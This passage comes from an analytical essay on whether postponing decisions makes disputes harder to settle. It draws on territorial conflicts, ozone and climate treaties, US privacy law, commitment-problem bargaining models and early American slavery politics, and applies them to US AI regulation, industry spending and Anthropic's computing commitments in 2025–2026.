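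Hassner compares the West Bank, the Spratly Islands and Kashmir, which differ in how easily they could be settled and how much symbolic value they had early on. The West Bank is a short drive from Israel's largest cities, and many Israelis and Palestinians already attached religious or national meaning to it when Israel captured it in 1967. Few physical obstacles hindered settlement, and the number of Israeli settlers, not counting East Jerusalem, has grown from a few thousand in the mid-1970s to about half a million. The Spratlys are scattered reefs and islets in the South China Sea, many of them under water at high tide. They had no permanent population to build a national story around, and for decades the claimants could put little on them except small garrisons. In Kashmir, high mountains limit settlement in much of the territory, but India and Pakistan have both treated it as a test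 of national identity since their first war over it in 1947. Its early symbolic value could therefore entrench the dispute much as settlers did in the West Bank.

Physical limits can also change. From late 2013, after Hassner wrote, China dredged sand onto seven of the Spratly reefs and built runways on three of them. A government that had expected the sea to keep this dispute soft would have been wrong within a decade. (The money sunk into such works is a further cause of hardening, as is any expectation that one side will grow stronger.)

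The comparison may explain why disputes harden in different ways, but it cannot show whether hardening prevents settlement, because all three disputes remain open. Testing that requires some disputes that ended. Israel captured the Sinai peninsula in the same war as the West Bank and had returned all of it to Egypt by 1982 under a peace treaty. The two disputes were the same age and involved the same occupier, so the number of years that had passed cannot explain why only the Sinai dispute was settled. The early perceptions Hassner describes could explain it, since few Israelis thought of the Sinai as part of their homeland.

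### Time or politicians?

Goddard, Pressman and Hassner debated the theory in *Correspondence* (2007), a year after it appeared. Goddard (2009) developed a rival explanation in a book about Jerusalem and Northern Ireland. She argues that radical political rhetoric made these territories indivisible, and that ancient hatreds or attachments to the land did not make this outcome inevitable.

Politicians have to justify their claims to territory, and they choose reasons that will appeal to the supporters they need. Some reasons allow that the other side may also have a legitimate claim, but others win over one audience by denying that the opponent has any claim at all. A politician who has built a coalition on that denial cannot easily drop it in negotiations. Goddard finds that this happened in Ulster as rival leaders fought for support over Irish self-rule. She calls indivisibility "a contingent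 outcome", meaning that it could have turned out otherwise, in a summary quoted in Duck of Minerva's *Territoriality and Beyond* (2009).

A review essay, *Thinking Territory Politically* (2010), objects that nearly all theorists of territory would agree that indivisibility is a political construct. That seems fair, and Hassner could agree too, since his theory is about perceptions. Politicians can create the perceptions he measures at the outset and draw the maps that later sharpen the boundary.

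The two accounts still have different implications for postponing a decision. If disputes harden gradually, each year of delay makes them a little more difficult to settle. If they harden when a leader stakes a coalition on a claim, a dispute could change little for decades and then harden within one election campaign. Goddard's account also helps explain why a dispute might soften, because a new leader with different supporters may not need the old justification. The return of the Sinai is consistent with both accounts. Menachem Begin, the Israeli prime minister who agreed to it, had spent his career claiming the West Bank on historical and religious grounds, but he had far less rhetoric to retract about the Sinai.

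Wiegand, in *Enduring Territorial Disputes*, offers an explanation that doesn't require anyone's perceptions to change. Disputes last because states often link a territorial claim to another issue, such as trade or migration, and keep the claim open to extract concessions on that issue. Such a government might settle quickly, however old the dispute, if it got what it wanted on the other issue, so the dispute's age would be little evidence that the land is hard to divide.

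### The same figures without any hardening

A more basic difficulty with inferring entrenchment from Hassner's figures is that easy disputes settle first, so those still open after 20 years are mostly ones that were hard from the beginning. The settlement rate would therefore fall with age even if no dispute became harder to settle.

Suppose there are 50 easy disputes and 50 hard ones. Every 20 years, the parties settle 90 percent of the remaining easy disputes and 10 percent of the remaining hard ones.

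| Age in years | Easy disputes open at start | Hard disputes open at start | Settled in the period | Share of open disputes settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 20–40 | 5 | 45 | 9 | 18% |
| 40–60 | 0.5 | 40.5 | 4.5 | 11% |

An observer who saw only the last column would conclude that disputes harden with age, and would be wrong about every one of them.

Settlement rates of 94 percent for easy disputes and 6.5 percent for hard ones can reproduce Hassner's figures almost exactly. Out of 100 disputes, the parties settle about 50 in the first 20 years, 6 in the next 20 and 5 in the following 35. A good fit is easy to get with three numbers to match and three to adjust (the two rates and the mix of easy and hard disputes), so it doesn't prove that disputes never harden. But the figures are as consistent with no hardening as they are with Hassner's view that disputes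 harden over time.

Some direct evidence suggests that disputes differ in how easily they can be settled. *Democracy and Border Settlement* examined territorial settlements since 1919 and found little sign that democracies were more likely than other regimes to settle their borders. The better predictors were whether international law favours one side's claims, whether the two states are allies, and how much the border matters to them. Some of these conditions can hold from the start of a dispute, as the selection reading requires, but others may change during it. Two states can become allies, and a border could become more important to them through the processes Hassner describes, so the finding does not rule out his explanation.

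Hassner's own forecast also partly supports the selection reading. If perceptions at the outset help predict which disputes will later resist settlement, then disputes differ from the start in how hard they are likely to be to settle. His theory is distinctive because it adds that the same dispute becomes harder to settle over time.

To test that claim, a researcher has to follow individual disputes and record what the parties would have accepted at different dates, which minutes of failed talks can help show. If a government offered to split a region in the fifth year of a dispute and refused the same split in the thirtieth, with no change in the military balance, that is evidence of entrenchment. If it refused in both years, the dispute was hard to settle from the start. A researcher could also compare disputes that looked alike at the outset but had different physical obstacles to settlement.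 Hassner predicts that those with fewer obstacles will harden faster, whereas selection alone would produce no difference.

An experiment would be a better test of whether delay itself makes disputes harder to settle. Economists have a similar problem with unemployment. People who have been out of work for a long time find jobs more slowly, which might be because of the wait itself or because employers were always less interested in them. To separate the two, Kory Kroft, Fabian Lange and Matthew Notowidigdo sent American employers about 12,000 fictitious résumés with randomly assigned lengths of unemployment. Invitations to interview fell as the time out of work increased, mostly over the first eight months, so in that market the wait itself hurt applicants' chances. Nobody can assign ages to border disputes at random. The closest equivalent in legislation would be a delay with an unrelated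 cause, such as a bill that fails because the session ran out of time, followed by a second attempt to pass the same text.

### When exhaustion helps

The theory of ripeness, developed by the political scientist I. William Zartman, implies nearly the opposite, that an old dispute may be easier to settle than a young one because both sides have had time to find out that they cannot win. In Zartman's theory, parties negotiate seriously once they believe they are in a "mutually hurting stalemate", where neither can win by escalating and the deadlock is painful to both. They must also believe that a negotiated way out is possible. Zartman regarded these conditions as necessary for serious talks but not sufficient for their success.

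The Carter Center's *Approaches to Solving Territorial Conflicts* (2010) covers two disputes that appear to have ended this way. Argentina and Chile almost went to war in 1978 over islands near the Beagle Channel, at the southern tip of South America, and signed a treaty in 1984 after the Pope mediated. Ecuador and Peru fought over their border in 1941, 1981 and 1995 before they settled it in 1998. Peru kept sovereignty over the most bitterly contested ground, and Ecuador received one square kilometre of it as private property for commemorating its soldiers. Negotiators found this substitute after more than half a century, when, according to Hassner's theory, substitutes should have been scarcest.

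Few people outside the region remember either settlement. Kashmir and Jerusalem are in the news every year, while journalists have nothing to report about a border that two governments have agreed on. Anyone who reasons from the famous cases is therefore looking at disputes that were not settled. A full count like the one Hassner cites is much better, though it can still miss disputes that officials resolved before anyone recorded them. Adding those would raise the early settlement rate and make the later decline look even steeper, whichever of the reasons already given explains it.

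Critics of ripeness theory usually complain that observers recognise ripeness only after talks have succeeded. Researchers can test the theory only if they look for evidence of the stalemate beforehand, such as leaders' private admissions that they cannot win. Zartman acknowledged that suffering for a cause can also make people less willing to give it up. In *The Israeli Withdrawals from Southern Lebanon and the Gaza Strip*, Geist Pinfold (2017) argues that neither withdrawal was simply a response to excessive casualties, although both look like cases of exhaustion. He also argues that neither was strictly unilateral, though both are usually described that way.

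Ripeness may be most useful for explaining timing. The dissertation *Dynamics of Settlement Failure and Litigation in Interstate Territorial Disputes* points out that features such as democracy and relative power often stay the same throughout a dispute, so they cannot explain why two states go to court in one year rather than another. It looks instead to events that make disputes, even long-dormant ones, ripe for legal settlement. Argentina signed its treaty with Chile a year after its military rule ended, a change that had little to do with the Beagle Channel. Such an event can produce a late settlement even in a dispute that has been hardening all along, so Hassner and Zartman could both be partly right.

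Ripeness is a weak argument for waiting, though. The parties find agreement easier because they have already suffered from the deadlock, and any assessment of the delay should include the soldiers who died on the border between Ecuador and Peru, even if the final talks went smoothly. Ripeness also requires the stalemate to hurt both sides. If an AI company makes its own training decisions until rules are agreed, the delay hurts people who want a limit but may not hurt the company. The company has more reason to negotiate when several states impose different duties on it, which may be why some developers now ask for a federal law.

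### Would anyone notice AI positions hardening?

Hassner's three processes have fairly close counterparts in legislation. Separate questions, such as audits and liability, could merge into one package that nobody will split. The line between the camps could become so clear that any compromise looks like desertion. A side could also start refusing substitutes that would serve its stated purpose equally well. For example, it might reject compulsory insurance because it had promised its supporters a licensing agency.

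In the United States, positions on AI would most likely harden by becoming part of party identity, as they did on climate change. In the late 1990s, about half of both Republicans and Democrats told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats said so, compared with roughly two-fifths of Republicans. The gap opened even as the scientific evidence was getting stronger. If the same happened with AI, the option value of waiting would shrink, because legislators might not act on what they had learned.

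The voting record so far shows little of this. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The vote was almost entirely along party lines, but the bill also covered taxes and health care, and probably few members were voting on AI. Seventeen Republican governors then asked Congress to drop the moratorium, and on July 1 the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. The margin exaggerates the agreement, because some senators who had favoured a shorter moratorium voted for removal after a compromise on one had just collapsed. Even so, Republicans would not have voted that way if their party's identity depended on preemption.

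In 2026, both sides of the preemption dispute still had support from both parties. June's draft preemption bill was bipartisan, and so were several of the shutdown proposals before Congress in November. California's experience also suggests that legislators can still find a substitute for a failed bill, since they settled for SB 53's disclosure duties only a year after the veto of SB 1047.

Some signs, however, suggest that the dispute is becoming partisan. California, New York, Illinois and Connecticut all had Democratic governors when they passed their frontier AI laws, while a Republican president ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws. Four states are too few to establish a pattern, and the governors' letter shows that Republicans disagree among themselves. The merging of separate disputes is perhaps further along. Anthropic and OpenAI both now propose federal safety duties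 together with limits on state law. That might make a trade possible, but it also lets a dispute over state powers delay a reporting rule that hardly anyone opposes.

Opinion polls suggest that the parties differ less about the danger of AI than about who should deal with it. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that about half of each party was more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. But 54 percent of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36 percent of Democrats. Because a Republican was president, many respondents may have been saying only whether they trusted him. If a Democrat takes office in January 2029 and the gap reverses, the question probably measures trust in the president. A gap that persisted would be better evidence that views about regulating AI had become part of party identity.

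## How investment and wide use raise the price of later rules

Delaying a rule can make it more expensive even if nobody's opinion hardens, because companies keep building and customers keep buying while the dispute is open, and both base their plans on current law.

A company that expects no limit buys equipment and signs contracts that pay off only if no limit arrives. This raises the adaptation cost, because a later rule forces the company to rebuild or to pay for things it cannot use. Customers then build the product into their own work, and a rule that changes the product disrupts people who never took part in the dispute. By then, the companies that would lose from a rule have more profit to spend on opposing it, and their suppliers, lenders and customers have reasons to help, which raises the costs of negotiation and conflict.

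Any of these steps can fail. The equipment may be just as useful under the rule, customers may find it easy to switch, and a company that has grown rich may decide it wants the rule. Expectations also matter a great deal, because a delay with a known end, like that of the Illinois audits, should not lead developers to build something unsuited to the rule.

### Ozone and climate

Governments have twice responded to an atmospheric danger with a framework treaty, which commits its members to research and further talks but sets no binding limits. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 dealt with the destruction of the ozone layer by chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Two and a half years later, governments agreed on binding limits in Montreal, where industrial countries promised to halve their CFC consumption by the end of the 1990s. They soon replaced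 this target with an almost complete phase-out by 1996.

The 1992 climate convention gave industrial countries a nonbinding aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set binding limits for those countries, but the United States never ratified it and Canada withdrew. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each country chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60 percent above their 1990 level.

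One reason for the difference is the number of producers. A couple of dozen companies made almost all the world's CFCs. The American chemical company DuPont alone made about a quarter, and CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue. Fossil fuels supplied more than four-fifths of the world's energy in 1992, thousands of companies produced them, and some governments depended on the income.

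DuPont could also hope to sell substitutes for CFCs. It had worked on them in the late 1970s but dropped most of the work around 1980, when further regulation looked unlikely. It resumed the work in 1986 and that September endorsed international limits, which would also bind its competitors. Coal and oil companies had no comparable product to sell in 1992, when solar power cost many times as much as coal power.

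During the ozone dispute, an American industry group valued equipment that relied on CFCs at well over $100 billion. But the Montreal Protocol's limits applied to making and trading the gases, so the owner of a refrigerator could run it until it wore out. A coal plant can last forty years and emits carbon dioxide for as long as it runs, so a strict limit on emissions forces its owner to modify it or close it early.

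These differences already existed when governments signed the two framework treaties. They explain why limits on CFCs were cheap and limits on carbon were expensive, but they do not show that waiting raised the cost of either. Chance also played a part, because British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole two months after the Vienna signing.

DuPont's research is better evidence about delay, because it allows a comparison within a single dispute. Chemists warned about CFCs in 1974, and the United States banned them in most spray cans in 1978. Over the following years, with no wider limit expected, refrigeration, foam and electronics used more CFCs while the search for substitutes nearly stopped. The eventual rule therefore had to cover more equipment, with fewer substitutes ready. Compliance was still affordable, in part because the threat of a rule was enough to restart the research.

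### What a decade of delay adds to the cost of climate policy

Economists have estimated how much delay adds to the cost of climate policy. *The Cost of Delaying Action to Stem Climate Change* (2014), a report by the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, draws on 106 pairs of simulations from 16 studies. The simulations in each pair have the same climate target but different start dates, so the difference in cost is due to the delay. On average, each decade of delay added about 40 percent to the cost of meeting the target.

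Estimates vary widely around the average. In one study, waiting from 2010 to 2020 raised the cost of meeting a strict target by 50 to 700 percent, depending on the model. If only non-industrial countries waited, the increase ranged from zero to about 200 percent.

Some of the council's choices lowered the average. Its main calculation omitted results in which costs rose by 400 percent or more, and the council could not estimate the cost of cases where delay made the target unreachable. Many of the models had the opposite effect because they search for the cheapest possible path, so a forced delay can never lower costs in them. Part of the finding therefore follows from the method. A few comparisons using other models found that delay saved money.

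The figure is also narrower than the cost of resolution, because it covers only the expense of cutting emissions, which is an adaptation cost, and leaves out negotiation and open conflict. The Council of Economic Advisers gives several reasons for the rise. Carbon dioxide accumulates, so a late start requires steeper cuts. Companies meanwhile build plants that are expensive to replace, and they have little reason to invent alternatives. The reasons about investment and invention could apply to AI almost unchanged. Accumulation has a counterpart in only a few places, such as the growing stock of published models that nobody can recall.

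Delaying emissions cuts also means they must be made faster. In 2019 the UN Environment Programme calculated that limiting warming to 2°C would have required cuts of 0.7 percent a year if serious cuts had begun in 2010, but would require 2.7 percent a year if they began in 2020. For 1.5°C, the required pace rose from 3.3 to 7.6 percent a year.

Over the same decade the price of solar panels fell by roughly 90 percent, much of it because of German subsidies and Chinese factories. Countries that waited could buy clean electricity far more cheaply because other countries had acted. If everyone had waited, the panels would have stayed expensive for longer.

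### Fifty years of American privacy law

The longest American example of such postponement concerns personal data. In 1965 the Johnson administration proposed combining federal records in a single database, but the plan failed after hearings on the danger to privacy. In 1973 an advisory committee at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare recommended a Code of Fair Information Practice. As Ramzanali and Lenhart summarise it, nobody should keep secret databases, people should be able to see and correct their records, and an organisation should use data only for the purpose it collected them for.

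The bill that Senator Sam Ervin introduced in 1974 covered private companies as well as government. Congress took the companies out before it passed the Privacy Act, and deferred rules for them by creating a commission to study them. The commission reported in 1977 and preferred different rules for different industries.

Congress then legislated piece by piece. The Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978 restricted federal agencies' access to bank records but not what the banks did with them. Congress passed the Video Privacy Protection Act of 1988 after a reporter found out which videos a Supreme Court nominee had rented. In the 1990s the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began to police online data under its general power over unfair or deceptive practices, often by holding companies to their own privacy policies. (California's SB 53 treats AI developers in much the same way.) In 2000 a majority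 of the commissioners asked Congress for an online privacy law, but a new chairman dropped the request the next year.

By 2022 a general federal privacy law looked close. A House committee approved one by 53 votes to 2, but it never reached the floor, largely because Californian politicians objected that it would override their state's stronger 2018 law. Another attempt failed in 2024. About twenty states now have general privacy laws. *FTC Oversight Hearing* (VanDruff and Cahill, 2026) reports that the FTC's chairman was still asking for a comprehensive federal law in April 2026.

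All three steps happened here. Companies built businesses on personal data, billions of people came to rely on free services funded by advertising, and some of those companies became among the richest in the world. But the committee's vote suggests that positions had not hardened much. The bill met a different obstacle. California had passed its own law in 2018, during the federal delay, and stood to lose it. If Congress had covered companies in 1974, there would have been no California law for the bill to override.

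The Privacy Act also shows the risk of acting early. Biometric Update's *US lawmaker unveils plan for sweeping overhaul of Privacy Act* reports that the Act's drafters had filing cabinets and mainframe computers in mind, and that its core structure has never been comprehensively reformed. Government agencies are still living with the mistakes of a fifty-year-old rule. In the terms of the earlier worked example, the cost K of correcting a wrong rule turned out to be high.

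### Does regulatory debt compound?

Ramzanali and Lenhart use this history to argue that makeshift laws make later laws harder to write, just as shortcuts in software make later changes harder. They see June's use of export controls against Anthropic as another shortcut. They say the same of narrow AI statutes, including the recent state laws, because these assume that a capable regulator and sound rules on data and competition already exist. They don't say the narrow laws are worse than nothing, but they want any AI law to start fixing the problems that earlier shortcuts left.

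The comparison with software works only if old measures obstruct new ones. Sometimes they do, as the 2022 privacy bill showed. Yale Journal on Regulation's *Congress Disapproved an Omnibus Rule* (2026) describes another case. In 2017 Congress struck down a broad Federal Communications Commission rule on broadband privacy. The commission later issued a much narrower rule, which updated its requirement that telephone companies tell customers about data breaches. Industry groups sued, arguing that the 2017 vote barred the new rule because the old one had contained a similar passage.

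Other cases fit the metaphor badly. Old code stays in a program until somebody removes it. A new federal statute can override old federal and state laws in one sentence, though finding the votes for that sentence is difficult. Lenhart (2026), one of the two writers, also offers a rival explanation in *Congressional Staffing Is the Biggest Tech Policy Problem No One Talks About*. Lenhart points out that congressional committees have just over half as many staff as at their peak in the early 1990s, and blames the shortage for narrow bills that lobbyists often help to write. A short-staffed Congress would pass patchy laws even on subjects where it had not postponed action.

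Postponing rules may also mean missing a period when they would be easier to pass. CSIS's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking* reports that in 2015, 74 percent of Democrats and 72 percent of Republicans thought technology companies had a positive effect on the country. After the 2016 election the parties moved apart on social media, and by 2021 they wanted opposite changes to the law that shields platforms from liability for what users post. Congress could probably have passed a moderate law more easily in 2015 than in 2021. But few people were asking for one in 2015, and it might well have addressed the wrong problems.

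The usual reply is that light rules helped the internet grow. The Cato Institute (2025) argues that the long-run harm of early regulation is the loss of products that never appear, which nobody can count. It contrasts today's busy state legislatures with the more restrained approach that accompanied the internet's rise. The International Center for Law & Economics' *ICLE Comments to OSTP on AI Regulatory Reform* would apply existing laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety to AI while the evidence comes in, which keeps later policy choices open.

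Europe's general privacy regulation, which took effect in 2018, offers some evidence of lost products. The economists Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel found that it drove about a third of the apps out of Google's store. Their study can't separate the effect of having strict rules at all from the effect of tightening them after developers had built the apps.

The reply also conflates light rules with undecided ones. In 1996 Congress passed a statute that shielded online platforms from liability for much of what their users posted. This was a binding rule in the platforms' favour, and investors could rely on it. A company that trains frontier models today has no such assurance about who would pay after a disaster.

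Both sides may be describing the same growth. Light regulation of the internet produced enormous benefits, as well as the companies that later had the most to lose from a privacy law. Growth during the wait reduces H, the net harm of waiting, and raises D1, the cost of deciding later. Ramzanali and Lenhart's history is persuasive about D1 but gives no estimate of it to compare with the benefits.

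### What AI companies have already committed

Anthropic's investment is the easiest to see because the company had to disclose its finances before selling shares to the public. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters report of September 2026, describes a confidential draft prospectus in which Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion on computing over a decade, mostly under the following terms.

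| Supplier | Amount in billions of dollars | Can Anthropic cancel? |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | 161.2 | Largely not |
| Google | 111.1 | No, it must pay any shortfall |
| Amazon | 110 | No, on similar terms |
| xAI | up to 84.5 | Largely, with 90 days' notice |
| Microsoft | 31.4 | Only after a serious breach by Microsoft |
| AMD | more than 20 | Not stated |

The Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft commitments add up to $413.7 billion, or about 80 percent of the September total. The amended public filing of November listed $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), $70.7 billion of this falls due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. The September figure rests on an earlier disclosure, so the 80 percent does not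 apply to the November total.

Sean (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, but pays only as they deliver the capacity. A rule that stopped new data centres from opening would therefore also postpone some of those payments.

Suppliers and lenders share the risk. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, relaying a Fortune report, describes a $63 billion deal in which Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone finance a new company that buys Broadcom's equipment and leases it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom could owe up to about $43 billion. Each of these firms now has a reason to oppose a long halt in training, whatever Anthropic's own view.

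Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, breaking the record of $75 billion that SpaceX, the owner of xAI, had set in June. Both figures are from CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI has filed confidentially to go public but will not list this year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

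Before Anthropic's listing, an opinion article in Common Dreams warned that once household pension and index funds held the shares, a vast constituency of investors would fight any slowdown. Anthropic set aside up to 20 percent of the offering for ordinary investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*), which would be about $16 billion of stock. But pension and index funds already held Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, so most of this constituency existed before Anthropic sold any shares.

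Anthropic's new shareholders also have little formal power over it. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company chooses most of the directors, and the founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. On the day of the listing, Amodei made a voluntary commitment to take as long as necessary over training and release and not to give in to business pressure (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). The voting structure gives him and the other founders the power to keep that commitment, but it does not stop investors from lobbying Congress.

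**Political spending.** Two networks of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, are on opposite sides of the debate over AI rules. Leading the Future wants light national rules that override state laws. Federal records show that by September it had $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz (Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*). Public First Action, which wants more oversight, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Meta planned to spend $65 million on state races (Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026)).

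The AI super PACs' spending produced poor results. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that they spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats and that most of the Republicans they backed in the closest races lost. In the most expensive fight, a Democratic primary in New York, Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act. Bores lost, but to a candidate who also campaigned on AI safety. After that primary, the super PAC networks largely avoided close races. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections.

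Money could still block AI rules. The $79 million is less than one ten-thousandth of Anthropic's computing commitments, so the industry could spend far more if a rule seriously threatened it. Money may also work better in lobbying over the wording of a bill, which attracts less attention than television advertising.

OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week, a figure now more than a year old. In the United States, 62 percent of adults told the Pew Research Center that they interact with AI at least several times a week. In the same research, which the Los Angeles Times cites, 58 percent worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating it. Many people evidently use AI and want stricter rules for it.

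### Which rules would cost more later

Computing contracts raise the cost of a later rule most when that rule halts training. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least 66 percent of Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. If that share applied to the $70.7 billion due over the following year, a twelve-month halt to all that work would leave Anthropic paying about $47 billion for idle machines. A two-month halt would cost about $8 billion.

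These are upper limits. Anthropic runs its computing as one shared pool and has had more customer demand than it could serve, so it could use many of the idle machines to serve customers. The payments would also be transfers to Google or Amazon, so society would lose only what the machines could have produced. Chips wear out or become outdated within several years, while coal plants last for decades, so today's equipment would not add to the cost of a rule for long. But developers keep replacing equipment and signing new contracts, and without any sign of a coming rule, the new contracts may be no easier to suspend than the old ones.

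A duty to test models before release would be much cheaper to impose late. During a sixty-day wait, the data centres could keep serving customers with the previous model. Audits and incident reports cost little compared with computing, and the contracts hardly affect them. Liability may work better after the companies have grown, since a developer with Anthropic's $146.6 billion in cash and available credit could pay for a disaster that would have bankrupted it three years ago.

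How much customers depend on AI is harder to judge. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, notes that much of Anthropic's revenue comes without long-term commitments and that many customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. They could move to OpenAI or Google within weeks. Being able to switch protects them from any one developer's troubles, but not from a rule that binds all developers. A hospital or bank that has reorganised its work around AI would object to losing the service, though it might not notice a rule that only delayed the next model.

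The dispute over federal preemption could follow the course of privacy law most closely. Every state that passes a frontier AI law gains officials who enforce it and politicians who take credit for it, and Congress would have to overcome their objections before it could preempt the law. Four states have such laws now, compared with about twenty that have general privacy laws.

Several things could keep later rules from becoming much harder to adopt. Frontier AI, like the CFC industry, has few producers, and some have asked for rules that would also bind their rivals, as DuPont did in 1986. The industry also lacks voters' support. On midterm night, they rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures, by Stan's count, and in October Sam Altman of OpenAI said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

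But a company's support for regulation depends on the terms. DuPont accepted a limit on a product that made up 2 percent of its sales, whereas frontier models are almost all of Anthropic's and OpenAI's business. Ramzanali and Lenhart observe that Anthropic's leaked draft bill went beyond anything the company had advocated in public, for instance by letting developers pay their own evaluators. Anthropic promised to rewrite parts of the draft after safety advocates objected.

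## Bargaining when one side expects to be stronger later

A company that asks for a federal AI law today may oppose it in five years, when it is richer and more customers depend on it. Anyone bargaining with the company today has to allow for that possibility. Political scientists have mostly studied this problem in wars, where no court can enforce a government's promises.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why governments ever fight. War destroys lives and wealth, so some peaceful division of whatever is in dispute would leave both sides better off. One of Fearon's explanations is that both sides hide their strength and bluff, so they fail to find that division. Another is the commitment problem, in which both sides can see a good division, but one will soon be stronger and nothing will then stop it from demanding more.

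### Why a weakening side may fight early

Suppose A and B dispute a benefit worth 10 a year for two years. If they fight, the winner keeps all the remaining benefit, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 1. A would win a fight now with probability 0.8, so fighting now is worth 0.8 × 20 − 1 = 15 to A and 0.2 × 20 − 1 = 3 to B. Both would do better with a peaceful split of 16 for A and 4 for B.

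Now suppose that A's chance of winning will fall to 0.3 next year. A fight over the one remaining year would then be worth 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2 to A, so B would offer only 2. Without a fight, A can expect at most all 10 this year and 2 next year, a total of 12, so A fights. B would promise 6 next year to prevent this, but A knows that B will have no reason to keep the promise.

If A's chance of winning will fall only to 0.7, a fight next year would be worth 6 to A, so B will have to offer that much. Peace is then worth 16 to A, and A settles. The turning point is a chance of 0.6, where peace and fighting are both worth 15 to A.

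In this example B dictates next year's terms, but the result doesn't depend on that. B's chance of winning will have risen to 0.7 by then, so it could get 6 by fighting and would accept nothing less. Even if A dictated the terms, A would get only 4 next year and 14 in all.

Fearon stresses that A, the weakening side, fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, not because it expects B to attack. A may understand B perfectly and think B no greedier than anyone else.

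Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a general condition that covers civil wars and coups as well as wars between states. It rests on four assumptions. The sides cannot bind themselves to future divisions, each can use force or some other power to lock in a share, using that power destroys part of what they are dividing, and the amounts they could lock in change over time. Bargaining then breaks down if

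δM_B(t+1) − M_B(t) > V − [M_A(t) + M_B(t)],

where M is what each side could lock in by fighting, V is the value of everything still in dispute, and δ is a discount for having to wait. The left side is the growth in B's power over one period. The right side is what the two sides together would save by not fighting. In the example, with no discounting, B could lock in 3 now and 6 next year, a gain of 3, while peace would save 20 − 15 − 3 = 2.

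Whether a shift in power leads to a fight depends on its size and speed. When both sides are very patient and the chance of winning shifts only once, Powell's condition becomes Δ > d/(1 − d), where Δ is the change in that chance and d is the share of the prize that fighting destroys. If fighting destroys a fifth of the prize, the chance of winning must change by more than 0.25 to cause a fight. If it destroys half, no shift is large enough. A large change spread over many years may never cause a fight, because the sides can adjust their bargain a little at a time.

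One remedy Fearon mentions is for the rising side to give up some of the sources of its new strength. European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains for this reason. In 1914, German leaders feared Russia's growing army, and Russia could not have credibly promised to restrain itself in the Balkans once it was stronger. Fearon thinks this made Germany more willing to risk a war, but he doubts that it caused the war by itself.

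### Slavery in the United States, 1787 to 1861

American politicians put off a national decision on slavery for more than seventy years. At the Constitutional Convention of 1787, southern delegates won a clause that stopped Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808. In exchange, as Ginsburg and Dixon recount, they let Congress regulate commerce by a simple majority instead of two-thirds.

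Some historians think the southerners accepted this bargain because they expected to control Congress by the time the protection expired. The National Park Service's *July 11, 1787*, a summary of one day's debate, reports that the delegates all seem to have believed the South would eventually have more people than the North. According to the Center for the Study of the American Constitution's *Population and Constitution-Making, 1774–1792* (2022), southern delegates therefore insisted on a census every ten years, with House seats reallotted after each one. But by 1860 the free states had about 19 million people and the slave states about 12 million, of whom nearly 4 million were enslaved.

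The dispute over importing enslaved people ended on schedule, when Congress banned imports from January 1, 1808, the first day the Constitution allowed. In the four years before the ban, traders landed about 40,000 Africans at Charleston. The Constitution set no date for ending slavery itself, and by 1808 the enslaved population was growing quickly without imports.

The South lost the House early but had an informal protection in the Senate. In *Institutions and Political Commitment* (2002), Weingast argues that an equal number of free and slave states gave each section a veto over national laws. Northerners had little reason to attack slavery in Congress because the attack was bound to fail. The two sections reached eight states each in 1796, and from then until 1850 Congress admitted new states roughly in pairs.

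| Year | Free states | Slave states | Enslaved people at the latest census |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1790 | 7 | 6 | 698,000 |
| 1800 | 8 | 8 | 894,000 |
| 1821 | 12 | 12 | 1,538,000 |
| 1850 | 16 | 15 | 3,204,000 |
| 1860 | 18 | 15 | 3,954,000 |

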